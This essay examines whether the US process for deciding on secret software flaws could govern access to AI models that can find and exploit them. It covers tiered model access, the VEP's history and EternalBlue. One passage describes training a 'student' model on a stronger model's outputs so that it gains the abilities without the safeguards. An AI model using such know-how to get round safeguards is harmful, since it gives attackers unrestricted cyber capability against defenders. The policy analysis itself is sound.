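# An equities review for AI models with offensive cyber skills: could the process used for secret software flaws decide who gets access?

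## What an equities review is and what it would decide about AI models

An equities review is a procedure in which government bodies with competing stakes weigh them case by case and reach one decision. Since about 2008 the United States has run one, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for software flaws that its agencies know about but the software's makers do not. Agencies decide whether to tell the maker, so that the flaw gets fixed, or to keep it secret for spying, police work or attack. In 2026 AI models became able to find and exploit such flaws in large numbers, and companies and the government began deciding case by case who may use these models. Those decisions involve many of the same competing interests, so the VEP is an obvious place to look for a template.

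### One flaw, two uses

In a hypothetical example, hospital staff use a remote-login program to reach patient records from home. Its programmer set aside room for a 64-character user name but forgot to make the program check the length. The extra characters in a longer name spill into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can choose them so that the computer runs them as instructions. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is working code or a method that uses the vulnerability, in this case a particular string of characters that opens the records without a password. The patch is a new version of the program that checks the length, and it protects only the hospitals that install it.

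The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maker does not know about the missing check and so cannot patch it. Willcockson explains in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* that the name means the maker has known about the flaw for zero days.

Now suppose a foreign defence ministry runs the same login program. An American intelligence officer who knows about the missing check can read the ministry's files until someone fixes it. If the officer tells the maker, the maker sends the patch to every customer, including the ministry. Fixing the hospitals' software therefore means fixing the ministry's too, but the longer the officer waits to report the flaw, the longer the hospitals are exposed to anyone else who finds it.

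Rob Joyce, then White House Cybersecurity Coordinator, argued against both reporting every flaw and withholding every flaw in the White House's 2017 *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. Joyce wrote that reporting them all would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and rival states will keep looking for flaws of their own, and that withholding them all was not a responsible position either. Joyce was defending the government's own process and had reason to make the middle course look like the only sensible one, but the trade-off is real.

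Outside government, the usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows a reasonable time for a patch, and only then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, allows 90 days. Four Comcast staff, writing for Aspen Digital in 2026, trace the practice to the late 1980s and the founding of a coordination centre for computer emergencies at Carnegie Mellon University. Before the practice became common, researchers sometimes published flaws at once, vendors sometimes denied them, and users suffered the consequences. An equities review decides whether to tell the maker at all, whereas coordinated disclosure assumes the maker will be told and leaves only the timing of publication to negotiate.

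### What "equity" means in government

In "equities review", an equity is an agency's or group's stake in how a decision comes out. The word has a narrower meaning in the handling of secret documents, where the National Archives' *Glossary of Terms* defines an equity as information in a classified document in which an agency "has an interest and needs to review before declassification". If a State Department memo contains a paragraph of CIA reporting, the CIA has an equity in that paragraph and must review it before anyone declassifies the memo.

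Joyce sorted the stakes in a software flaw into four groups. For the login program, the defensive equity is the safety of the hospitals, and the intelligence, law enforcement and operational equity is access to the ministry. The commercial equity is that the maker may lose customers if people learn that the US government knew about the flaw and kept quiet. The international equity is that allied governments may also run the program.

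Four federal bodies hold several of these stakes and recur in the debate over AI models:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has a stake on both sides.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and the like to defend themselves.
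- The Commerce Department promotes American business and administers export controls on commercial technology.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits inside Commerce at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

CAISI's newer official name is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its NIST web page. The wording follows President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

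### How a review differs from a licence, a test and an export control

All four instruments can restrict who gets a technology, or feed into a decision to restrict it, and people easily run them together.

Under a licence regime, an applicant needs permission before acting, and a regulator checks the application against set conditions. An equities review has no applicant. In the VEP, agencies decide what to do with knowledge the government already holds, and neither the maker of the login program nor the hospitals take part. This process fits AI models poorly, because a company owns the model and will expect to take part.

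According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, with a focus on risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. Such an evaluation can measure the share of flaws for which a model writes working exploits. Deciding whether a regional hospital chain should have the model next week also requires facts about the hospitals, the attackers and rival models, which no test of the model can supply.

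An export control governs what may go to foreign countries and foreign persons, so it does not stop a domestic criminal from getting a model. The instruments can still overlap. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced AI models, expressly disclaims mandatory licensing but leaves open the use of export controls. The firm thinks a model that the government singles out for its cyber abilities becomes a strong candidate for those controls.

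### What makes a model cyber-capable

A cyber-capable model is a general AI model skilled enough at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to help an attacker substantially. Developers have set their own thresholds for what counts as substantial help. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) puts a model in the company's "High" category if it can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. According to the same post, the scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November.

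Contests differ from real attacks, but models had also been finding real flaws for a while. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, lists a flaw in the widely used database SQLite that an AI agent found and patched on its own in 2024, 15 zero-days that Berkeley researchers found with the leading models of spring 2025, and about 20 that Google's Big Sleep agent found that summer. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers support, and used the list to argue that the abilities of models in 2026 should have surprised nobody.

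How quickly a model can write exploits matters even for flaws that are no longer secret. In Anthropic's testing, its Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An organisation that takes a month to install patches is open to that kind of attack for the whole month.

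Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are general-purpose models, as Meserole stressed, rather than purpose-built weapons. The skills a model needs to repair a large program also help it break one. A bank's security team might give a model the code of its payment server, ask for a list of flaws, and then ask for a working exploit for each so that engineers know which flaws are real and urgent. A criminal who had obtained the same code would make the same two requests, perhaps in the same words. OpenAI acknowledges that attack and defence "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques", and that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely hurting defensive work.

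OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login credentials. For the many other requests, the developer can infer little about the purpose from the text, so it has to refuse everybody, accept some misuse, or find out who is asking. Every scheme for restricting access does the last of these to some degree.

The gains and losses from restriction also fall unevenly. Meserole expects the greatest harm among small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. They have thin defences but were previously not worth a skilled attacker's time, and that changes once attacks are cheap to automate. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the most powerful tools, the longer they stay vulnerable. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* makes a case for restriction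 based on the same defenders, arguing that managing access can buy them time to prepare. But it acknowledges that many of them lack the money, expertise or trust to use AI for defence at all. If that is right, a head start does little for a rural water utility unless somebody also helps the utility use it.

### The range of access choices

A developer has several options between withholding a model entirely and releasing it to everyone. They differ in who can use the model and how much access the developer can later revoke.

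| Access choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | Widen access at any time |
| Government only | Chosen agencies | Withdraw access, unless an agency runs its own copy |
| Trusted partners | Organisations picked by name before general release | Monitor use and withdraw access |
| Vetted users | Anyone who applies and passes a check of identity and purpose | Monitor use and close individual accounts |
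| General release with safeguards | Anyone, with refusals and blocks on dangerous requests | Tighten the safeguards or switch the service off |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Nothing that reaches the copies already made |

Giving access to trusted partners is very different in practice from giving it to vetted users. In April 2026, about 40 organisations had Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was adding tiers to a programme that unlocks more powerful capabilities at higher levels of verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In a trusted-partner scheme, the developer uses its own judgement to assess a short list of names. Vetting needs a checking procedure that can keep out impostors, but it reaches defenders whom the developer would not have thought to invite.

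A single model can occupy several rows of the table. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable goes to all users with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels. The default had standard safeguards. Verified defenders got more precise safeguards, suited to work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised tasks such as authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. A reviewing body would therefore have to decide which safeguards apply to which groups of users, rather than rule a whole model "released" or "restricted". It would also have to revisit those decisions over time, since developers often use staged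 access, releasing a model first to chosen users and later to wider groups.

Open-weight models are an exception, because access to them can't be adjusted after release. Anyone can download and run such a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of it, but neither CAISI nor Z.ai can recall the model. Open models also weaken the restrictions on closed ones. Meserole described how a developer can train a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The student gains the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then publishes the student model, any attacker can use those abilities without restriction.

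### The access question and the disclosure question

The access question has three parts: who should decide which row or rows of the table apply to a given model, what criteria they should use, and what right the losing parties should have to challenge the decision.

Writing for Aspen Digital, Comcast staff describe a system in which developers alone decide who gets access. They object that no single company can know the full range of technology used across power, finance and communications, so whole sectors may go without access. They also object that an excluded firm cannot tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or connections. Comcast runs a large communications network and would probably apply for access, so its staff have an interest in open rules, but the objections hold for any excluded firm. Alternatives to having developers decide include a single agency, a board of agencies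 modelled on the VEP, and a board with members from outside government.

The criteria would have to cover at least how much a model helps an attacker, how many defenders could use it, how securely they would handle it, and how long it would take for another developer's model to match it (the catch-up time). The Aspen Digital paper proposes five questions for a public framework: who is eligible, what participants owe in return, how access widens, who convenes the process, and who writes the rules. None of these questions covers what recourse a refused applicant would have.

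That omission matters because the right to challenge a decision could belong to a developer whose model the government wants to hold back, a bank left off the list, or an agency that other agencies have outvoted. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber abilities. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). There is a plausible case for secrecy, since a published benchmark would show developers how to stay just below the threshold and show attackers what the NSA worries about, but secrecy also leaves a developer with no way to find a mistake.

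The disclosure question is what the government does with flaws it finds by using such a model. The Next Web, relaying another outlet's reporting, wrote in June 2026 that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that unnamed sources thought the agency could use it against networks in countries including China and Iran. The sourcing is thin, but suppose the NSA's copy of a model did find two hundred zero-days in a popular brand of router. Deciding who may use the model would not settle whether the router's maker is told about them. The VEP exists to make that disclosure decision, but it binds only the government. A bank that found the same flaws with the same model would normally report them through coordinated disclosure.

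The two questions need separate answers, but the same agencies have a stake in both. An intelligence agency that hopes to keep using the router flaws has a reason to oppose giving the model to defenders who would use it to find and fix those flaws.

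## How the US government began weighing secret software flaws, 2008 to 2016

The NSA breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, and for much of the twentieth century those two jobs seldom conflicted. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* illustrates this with two cipher machines from the Second World War. Germany used Enigma and the United States used SIGABA, so Allied codebreakers could attack one without weakening the other. The two jobs came into conflict once governments, terrorists and ordinary citizens all used the same operating systems, phones and internet routers.

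At first the NSA settled such conflicts by itself. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016), the agency built an internal process in the early 2000s that compared the intelligence gained and lost by each choice, and the NSA director had the final say. Agencies whose only interest was defence had no formal part in the process.

### The policy of 2010

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a cybersecurity directive that called for a plan to use offensive capabilities to defend American systems. Schwartz and Knake (2016), in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*, trace the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to that plan, which recommended a common process because newly found flaws "may present competing equities". A working group under the Director of National Intelligence wrote the policy during 2008 and 2009, and the final document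 is dated 16 February 2010.

The public did not know about the policy for four years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 6 May 2014 and sued on 1 July. Officials released a heavily redacted version in September 2015, with every reference to offensive use blacked out, and a fuller version in January 2016.

Even the September text, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), is detailed enough to trace how a case would have proceeded if an NSA analyst had found the missing length check in the hospitals' login program in March 2010.

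1. The analyst's office checks that the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known. A publication makes a flaw "publicly known" only if it discusses both the specific flaw and how to exploit it.
2. The office notifies the executive secretariat, which belongs to the NSA's own defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate. The secretariat informs the other participants by the end of the next working day.
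3. Experts from the agencies with a stake discuss the flaw and write a recommendation.
4. The Equities Review Board, made up of senior officials who can commit their agencies, ratifies the recommendation or, if its members cannot agree, takes a majority vote.
5. An agency that disagrees can appeal. Redactions hide who hears the appeal and most of the deadlines.

If the board decides to disseminate information about a flaw, government cyber defence centres receive it, and the Department of Homeland Security can pass it to companies within limits the board sets. The unredacted text mentions vendors among the possible recipients but does not require anyone to tell the vendor whose product has the flaw. Redactions hide what happens after the board decides to restrict the information.

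Several provisions favoured the NSA. Flaws found before the policy took effect were exempt, although agencies were supposed to volunteer especially dangerous ones. Flaws in government equipment or cryptography that the NSA had certified went to the NSA, which would submit them for review "as appropriate". The policy listed Homeland Security, the main civilian defender, among "other participants" who could join when they identified a stake of their own.

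Healey adds that the policy provided no periodic review of flaws the government had kept, but the document is less clear. It required the secretariat to record when each vulnerability was "up for review", so the drafters apparently expected some later review, but no visible passage requires one or sets an interval.

Agencies barely used the process at first. A former National Security Council staff member told Healey that the VEP was "dormant" after 2010 and that the NSA kept running its own review without formally including others. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, admitted to *Wired* in 2014 that agencies had not fully carried out the policy. He also said that disclosure had been the default since 2010. The policy's visible text contains no such preference, though a redacted passage might.

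### The "nobody but us" test

Until 2014, the NSA usually decided for itself whether to disclose a flaw. One of its criteria was NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", which allowed the agency to keep a flaw secret if it believed that only the United States could exploit it.

In Buchanan's account, the NSA first asks who uses the flawed product. If only a foreign military does, keeping the flaw secret endangers no Americans, so there is no trade-off. If Americans use it too, the NSA asks what an attacker would need besides knowledge of the flaw, such as huge computing power, rare mathematical skill or access to particular cables, and which rivals have those things. If none do, the agency can keep the flaw secret and still believe that no one else can use it against Americans. If a rival could exploit it, the case for a patch becomes much stronger.

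Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, argued that the agency was "not ethically or legally compelled to try to patch" a flaw such as an encryption weakness that takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit.

Buchanan describes a real weakness that might have passed the test. Many programs agree on secret keys using Diffie-Hellman, a method that relies on a large prime number, and many of them reuse the same prime. By one estimate, a computer costing several hundred million dollars could crack one such prime a year, and cracking the first would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted links that companies use for remote work. The NSA, with a budget above $10 billion, could afford the machine. The public does not know whether the NSA built one or how much computing power foreign intelligence agencies have. The test therefore depends on an estimate of rivals'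 capacity that outsiders cannot check and that the NSA could get wrong.

Ordinary software flaws fit the test less well. Anyone who knows about the missing length check in the login program can exploit it with a laptop. Treating that flaw as NOBUS means assuming that no rival will find it, buy it or steal the exploit. That assumption is weakest for flaws the government has bought, since the seller may have other customers. Budget documents leaked by Edward Snowden put the NSA's "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" at $25.1 million.

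Keeping a flaw secret is a bet that rivals won't find it, and people still disagreed about how good a bet it was. Healey cites Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who argued in 2016 that there was no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese zero-days overlapped with American ones. If they don't overlap, the United States loses an intelligence source when it reports a flaw, while its rivals lose nothing. Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director, answered that "we are not the smartest guys on the planet". Healey replied that fewer bugs are better even if the overlap is small. The disagreement depends largely on how often different people find the same flaw independently, which later studies tried to measure. A developer that withholds an AI model because it thinks rivals are far behind makes a similar bet about how long they will take to catch up.

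### Heartbleed and Daniel's nine questions

Policy began to change with the Snowden leaks of 2013. That December, a review group President Obama had appointed recommended that the National Security Council staff run an interagency process, and that the government use zero-days only rarely, briefly, and for high-priority intelligence. Obama adopted a new policy in January 2014, but it was classified.

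In April 2014 a security firm announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Because OpenSSL was missing a length check, an attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back whatever lay next to it in memory, including passwords and keys. On 11 April Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it. The Director of National Intelligence's office denied this the same day. On 12 April the National Security Council said that the government should disclose flaws unless there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need" (*NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities*, 2014).

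*Heartbleed* (Daniel, 28 April 2014) listed nine questions to ask when an agency wanted to keep a flaw secret. Some can be answered largely with evidence, while others are matters of judgement.

| Daniel's question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| How much do core internet systems, other critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems use the product? | Good: sales records, network scans and government inventories |
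| Does the flaw pose significant risk if it stays unpatched? | Good on what an attacker gains, because engineers can test it |
| How much harm could a hostile state or criminal group do with it? | Some: past attacks through similar flaws, though attackers' plans are guesswork |
| How likely is the government to know if someone else is exploiting it? | Some: agencies know where they have sensors but cannot count the attacks they miss |
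| How badly does the government need the intelligence? | Little: the agency that wants the flaw supplies most of the answer |
| Are there other ways to get it? | Some: the agency can list its other sources, which few outsiders can check |
| Could the government use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it? | Some: the planned length of an operation, though this is mostly a choice |
| How likely is someone else to discover it? | Some: rediscovery rates for large groups of flaws, but little about any single one |
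| Can anyone patch the flaw or otherwise reduce the danger? | Good: engineers can test a fix and see whether the maker still issues updates |

The board's evidence is strongest on how exposed Americans are and whether the flaw can be fixed, and weakest on the value of the intelligence. The agency asking to keep the flaw secret knows far more about that value than anyone else on the board. Homeland Security can count the hospitals that run the login program, but it has little basis for disputing the agency's claims about how valuable the foreign ministry's files are.

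Daniel gave the questions no weights and wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules". The post described a process "biased toward responsibly disclosing the vulnerability", which is looser than the review group's standard that flaws be used only rarely and briefly. The post was still unusually open about signals intelligence. The change in who decided was probably more important. Daniel now chaired the review board from the White House, while the NSA kept the secretariat. The written policy changed less, and EFF (2015) found that none of the policy documents the government had released by that spring was newer than 2010.

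### What the 91% figure counted

In November 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, said that "by orders of magnitude" the agency shared most of the vulnerabilities it found. The NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015), dated 30 October, stated that the agency had historically released more than 91% of vulnerabilities in products that had gone through its internal review and were "made or used in the United States". Vendors had fixed some of the other 9% before the NSA told them, so the share it withheld for national security reasons was below 9%. Rogers had spoken of "orders of magnitude", but a ratio of 91 to 9 is about ten to one, or one order of magnitude.

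Without a total, the NSA's percentage does not show how many flaws stayed secret or how serious they were. Schneier pointed out in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that 9% could mean 1 flaw, 10 or 1,000. The Japan Times (2015) reported the claim as covering "the most serious flaws", but the NSA's statement does not rank flaws. An agency could report 91 minor bugs, keep nine that give access to every copy of Windows, and publish the same figure.

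The statement also leaves out when the NSA disclosed the flaws. Current and former officials told the paper that the agency often used flaws to carry out its own attacks before reporting them. A flaw exploited for two years and then disclosed would count towards the 91%.

The figure leaves out flaws that did not go through the review. EFF noted that the NSA had set some unstated threshold for entering its internal process. By definition, the figure excludes flaws in products neither made nor used in the United States. In October 2016 a senior NSA official told Healey that the retained share also left out flaws the agency considered trivial and flaws in software that vendors no longer updated. Because "historically" has no start date, the figure mixes years of internal NSA decisions with the period after the White House took over.

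### Healey's estimate of the stockpile

Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, worked with graduate students to estimate the number that the NSA had left out. They concluded with moderate confidence that before 2014 the government had kept dozens of flaws a year, and with high confidence that it had since kept fewer than ten a year. They also estimated, with moderate confidence, that it held dozens in total in 2016. All three estimates cover only American and allied products.

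For the earlier period they relied on interviews with former officials and on the NSA's purchasing budget, which suggested between 50 and 250 flaws a year. They also assumed that the 91% figure was roughly right, so their estimate does not independently test it. For the later period their best evidence was a press report that in one year, probably 2015, the government had kept about two of some 100 flaws it reviewed. A former official involved in the process later repeated that figure in print. The researchers also noted that the security company Symantec had counted only 54 zero-days used in attacks worldwide in 2015, and reasoned that more should have surfaced if the United States, China, Russia and others each held hundreds.

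The stock stays small in their estimate because vendors and rivals find some of the flaws, and each use of a flaw risks revealing it. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the total depends on recent additions. Suppose that each year the government lost half the flaws it already held and added new ones, 50 a year through 2013 and 5 a year afterwards. It would hold about 100 at the end of 2013 and about 21 at the end of 2016. If it had kept adding 50 a year, it would still hold about 100.

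Healey acknowledged that the total depends heavily on the low figure for the years since 2014. That figure comes from a leak about flaws that agencies had submitted, so it leaves out any they never submitted. Healey kept the estimate after the first leak of NSA hacking tools in August 2016, arguing that a few zero-days in one cache were hardly evidence of a hoard.

### The iPhone tool that escaped review

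One such case was already public. In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered Farook's locked work iPhone. A magistrate ordered Apple to help unlock it, and Apple contested the order. In March 2016 the FBI dropped the case because an outside party had sold it a way to unlock the phone. FBI director James Comey suggested that the price was more than $1 million, although Healey refers to reports of a six-figure sum. Fortune (2016), citing unnamed sources, reported that the seller was a company outside the United States.

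The day after the FBI announced that it had got into the iPhone, Knake applied Daniel's nine criteria to the case in *FBI to Apple*. Knake, who had helped to run the VEP at the White House, judged that seven of them favoured telling Apple about the flaw. The other two, the FBI's need for the data and the lack of another way to get it, favoured secrecy. Knake doubted, correctly, that the board would ever see the case.

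On 27 April 2016, FBI official Amy Hess explained why the bureau would not disclose how it had accessed a locked iPhone. In a statement quoted in *FBI says it won't disclose how it accessed locked iPhone* (Tucker, 2016), she said the FBI had bought the use of a method but not "the rights to technical details about how the method functions", and that the review board had nothing to assess without them. Healey adds that a non-disclosure agreement barred the FBI from seeking those details.

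The 2010 policy covered flaws that the government or its contractors found, and those that companies or allies disclosed to the government. Knake wrote that the iPhone flaw would have entered the process if an FBI laboratory or a defence contractor had found it. But by 2016, companies were selling finished hacking tools with customer support, and they kept the underlying flaws secret because a patch would end the sales. The FBI could open the phone without knowing which flaw the tool used. Similarly, an agency that rents a company's AI model can use an ability it has no right to inspect.

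Comey denied that the bureau had shaped the purchase to avoid review and, according to Healey, said it bought so little because of cost. But he was also reluctant to see the flaw repaired, saying at Kenyon College that April, "If we tell Apple, they're going to fix it". In May he called the VEP an "informal process", according to the privacy group EPIC's overview, *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*.

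EPIC also describes a case in which the FBI used a flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser to identify visitors to a child-abuse site. Mozilla asked to intervene in a defendant's trial to learn what the flaw was. The judge refused and told Mozilla to take its concerns to the government, but the VEP gave the company no way to do that.

### The reforms Schwartz and Knake proposed

In June 2016 Schwartz and Knake, both former National Security Council officials, proposed ten changes. They thought the revived process worked well, a judgement partly on their own record, but worried that a later administration could let it lapse again. An executive order, in their plan, would make seven changes:

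- It would bind every agency. The VEP was an agreement among agencies, with few consequences for one that stayed out.
- The government would publish the main criteria for disclosure. Daniel's list described only what Daniel wanted to know.
- The order would name the agencies involved, the steps they follow and the person who makes the final decision.
- Officials would periodically review every flaw they kept, and disclose it once they had met their objective or the balance had shifted.
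- Agencies could no longer sign non-disclosure agreements with sellers. They would have to buy exclusive rights, including the right to disclose.
- Homeland Security would take over the secretariat. The NSA was merging its defensive directorate with its spying one, which made its neutrality harder to defend.
- The secretariat would publish yearly totals of flaws found, disclosed and kept, and the average time before disclosure.

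The other three were for Congress. Its committees would watch the process more closely, and inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would audit it. Congress would also pay for more vulnerability research, so agencies could find a replacement for each flaw they were using and report the old one sooner.

Hennessey (2016), in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy*, found some of the proposals useful and a few counterproductive. If non-disclosure agreements were banned, a company that expects to sell the same iPhone tool to many police forces would charge far more for exclusive rights, or refuse to sell. Schwartz and Knake accepted this drawback because a seller free to find other buyers might supply a hostile state. The yearly totals they proposed would have supplied the number missing from the 91% statement, but would not have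 shown how severe the retained flaws were.

Healey endorsed most of the plan and proposed an additional rule that agencies could not use a flaw until the board had approved keeping it. Otherwise, an agency could stall the review while it exploited the flaw, then disclose it and take credit for doing so. Healey also wanted retired industry experts with security clearances to advise the board, because a current employee of one software company would have a conflict of interest in judging a competitor's flaws.

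## The leaked hacking tools and the public charter of 2017

On 13 August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a cache of hacking tools online and offered to auction more. Most experts believe the tools came from the NSA. No one bought them, and on 14 April 2017 the group gave away another large batch, including several exploits for Microsoft Windows. Within eleven weeks attackers had used one of these, EternalBlue, in two attacks that spread around the world. The White House came under pressure to explain how it decided which flaws to keep secret, and it published the rules in November 2017.

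Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Many suspected Russia. Investigators also looked at Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor who later pleaded guilty to keeping classified defence documents, but the group kept posting signed messages while he was in custody.

### When Microsoft learned of the flaw

EternalBlue exploits a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker sends specially built packets, and the target computer runs whatever code the attacker chooses. The attack needs no password and no mistake by the user, so a program that carries the exploit can copy itself from one machine to the next.

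The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to Arkansas Online (2020), and a former agency hacker compared it to "fishing with dynamite". *Trump administration pulls back curtain on secretive cybersecurity process*, a Washington Post article in News India Times, adds that years before the leak, NSA officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but they kept it secret.

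The agency changed its mind after it learned of the theft. According to the Post's account, relayed in Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, officials then warned Microsoft privately but did not tell anyone else how serious the flaw was. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The company labelled the update critical, but hospital IT staff had no official warning that a stolen NSA exploit was about to appear.

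The date of the NSA's warning remains unclear. On the day of the leak, Microsoft told reporters that no one else had contacted it about the Shadow Brokers' material. emptywheel (2017) quoted that statement and counted at least 96 days in which the NSA could have warned the company. A day after the leak, Fortune (2017) cited a widely read Twitter account's claim that the NSA had warned Microsoft in March. Both could be true if the NSA described the flaw without mentioning the stolen tools. But a March warning would have left Microsoft less than two weeks to write and test a patch, so the agency may well have warned it earlier.

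The CIA seems to have handled its own leak worse. WikiLeaks began publishing files on the agency's hacking tools in March 2017, and officials told Reuters they had known about the breach since late 2016. Schwartz, who by then coordinated a coalition of software and security companies, recalled that many firms "found out about it from the press".

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The first attack, WannaCry, began on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded $300 to $600 in bitcoin to unlock them. According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), it started in Britain and Spain and went on to hit hospitals, businesses, governments and home users. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries, and estimates of the losses run from $4 billion to more than $8 billion. NotPetya followed on 27 June.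 It struck mainly in Ukraine and spread partly through EternalBlue.

Hackers working for North Korea, Russia and China all picked up the EternalBlue exploit, according to a 2019 New York Times article that Task & Purpose reprinted. The article also blamed EternalBlue for an attack that had frozen the city of Baltimore's computers for weeks. Nicole Perlroth, one of its reporters, later wrote that the exploit was not responsible, so some of the damage blamed on the NSA had another cause.

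In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He blamed governments for stockpiling flaws they could not keep secret. Alex Abdo of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute replied that Microsoft was shifting the blame for selling a vulnerable product.

### How much of the damage came from secrecy

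Secrecy did the clearest harm before a patch was available in March 2017. A Chinese hacking group known as Buckeye had reportedly been using NSA exploit code of the same family since March 2016, probably after finding the agency's software and adapting it. For about a year, Buckeye's targets could not fix the flaw. The NSA's "nobody but us" test concerned what rivals could work out for themselves, but Buckeye probably got a finished exploit from the NSA.

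WannaCry and NotPetya are harder to blame on secrecy, because they came 59 and 105 days after Microsoft's patch. Daniel pointed out in FCW's *What the PATCH Act doesn't do* (2017) that vendors still have to issue a patch and users still have to install it, which "doesn't happen 100 percent consistently". Some victims couldn't get the March patch, because Microsoft had limited it to versions of Windows it still supported and to customers who paid for extended support. Microsoft released a free fix for Windows XP and other old versions on 13 May, the day after WannaCry struck.

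Earlier disclosure would probably have reduced the damage, though nobody can say by how much. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, users would have had five years to install the patch instead of two months, and later versions of Windows would have shipped without the flaw. But millions of computers were still vulnerable to EternalBlue in late 2018, more than a year and a half after the patch, so many would have stayed exposed under any policy. The bigger difference may be that criminals would have had to write their own exploit instead of downloading one that the NSA had used for years.

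Theft is therefore a separate risk of keeping a flaw secret, besides the risk that someone else finds it. Daniel's nine questions of 2014 covered rediscovery but not the chance that the agency would lose its own exploit. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said the government had to explain how it would keep its exploits safe, whether it held two or two thousand. Joyce agreed in the White House statement that agencies should guard flaws as carefully as the armed forces guard weapons, but he gave no details. A company that withholds an AI model runs a similar risk, since someone could steal the model.

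The EternalBlue case is a poor test of the interagency review. The government found the flaw sometime before 2014, according to Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. In those years the VEP was dormant, and the NSA mostly decided on its own whether to disclose flaws. The public does not know whether the board ever reviewed EternalBlue after the White House revived the process, or what the NSA learned in five years of using it. Without knowing what the NSA learned, outsiders cannot judge whether keeping the flaw secret was worth the harm.

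### The charter's steps

On 15 November 2017, Joyce released the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the VEP charter. Joyce said the process had not changed substantially. But the White House had treated its workings as privileged. Now outsiders could read most of the rules, including the kind of deadlines that censors had blacked out of the 2010 policy.

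Suppose that an NSA analyst had found the missing length check in the hospitals' login program in 2018. The case would have gone through these steps:

1. The NSA submits the flaw to the VEP's secretariat as soon as it can. The submission describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends either disseminating or restricting the information.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies all the member agencies and asks any with a stake to respond.
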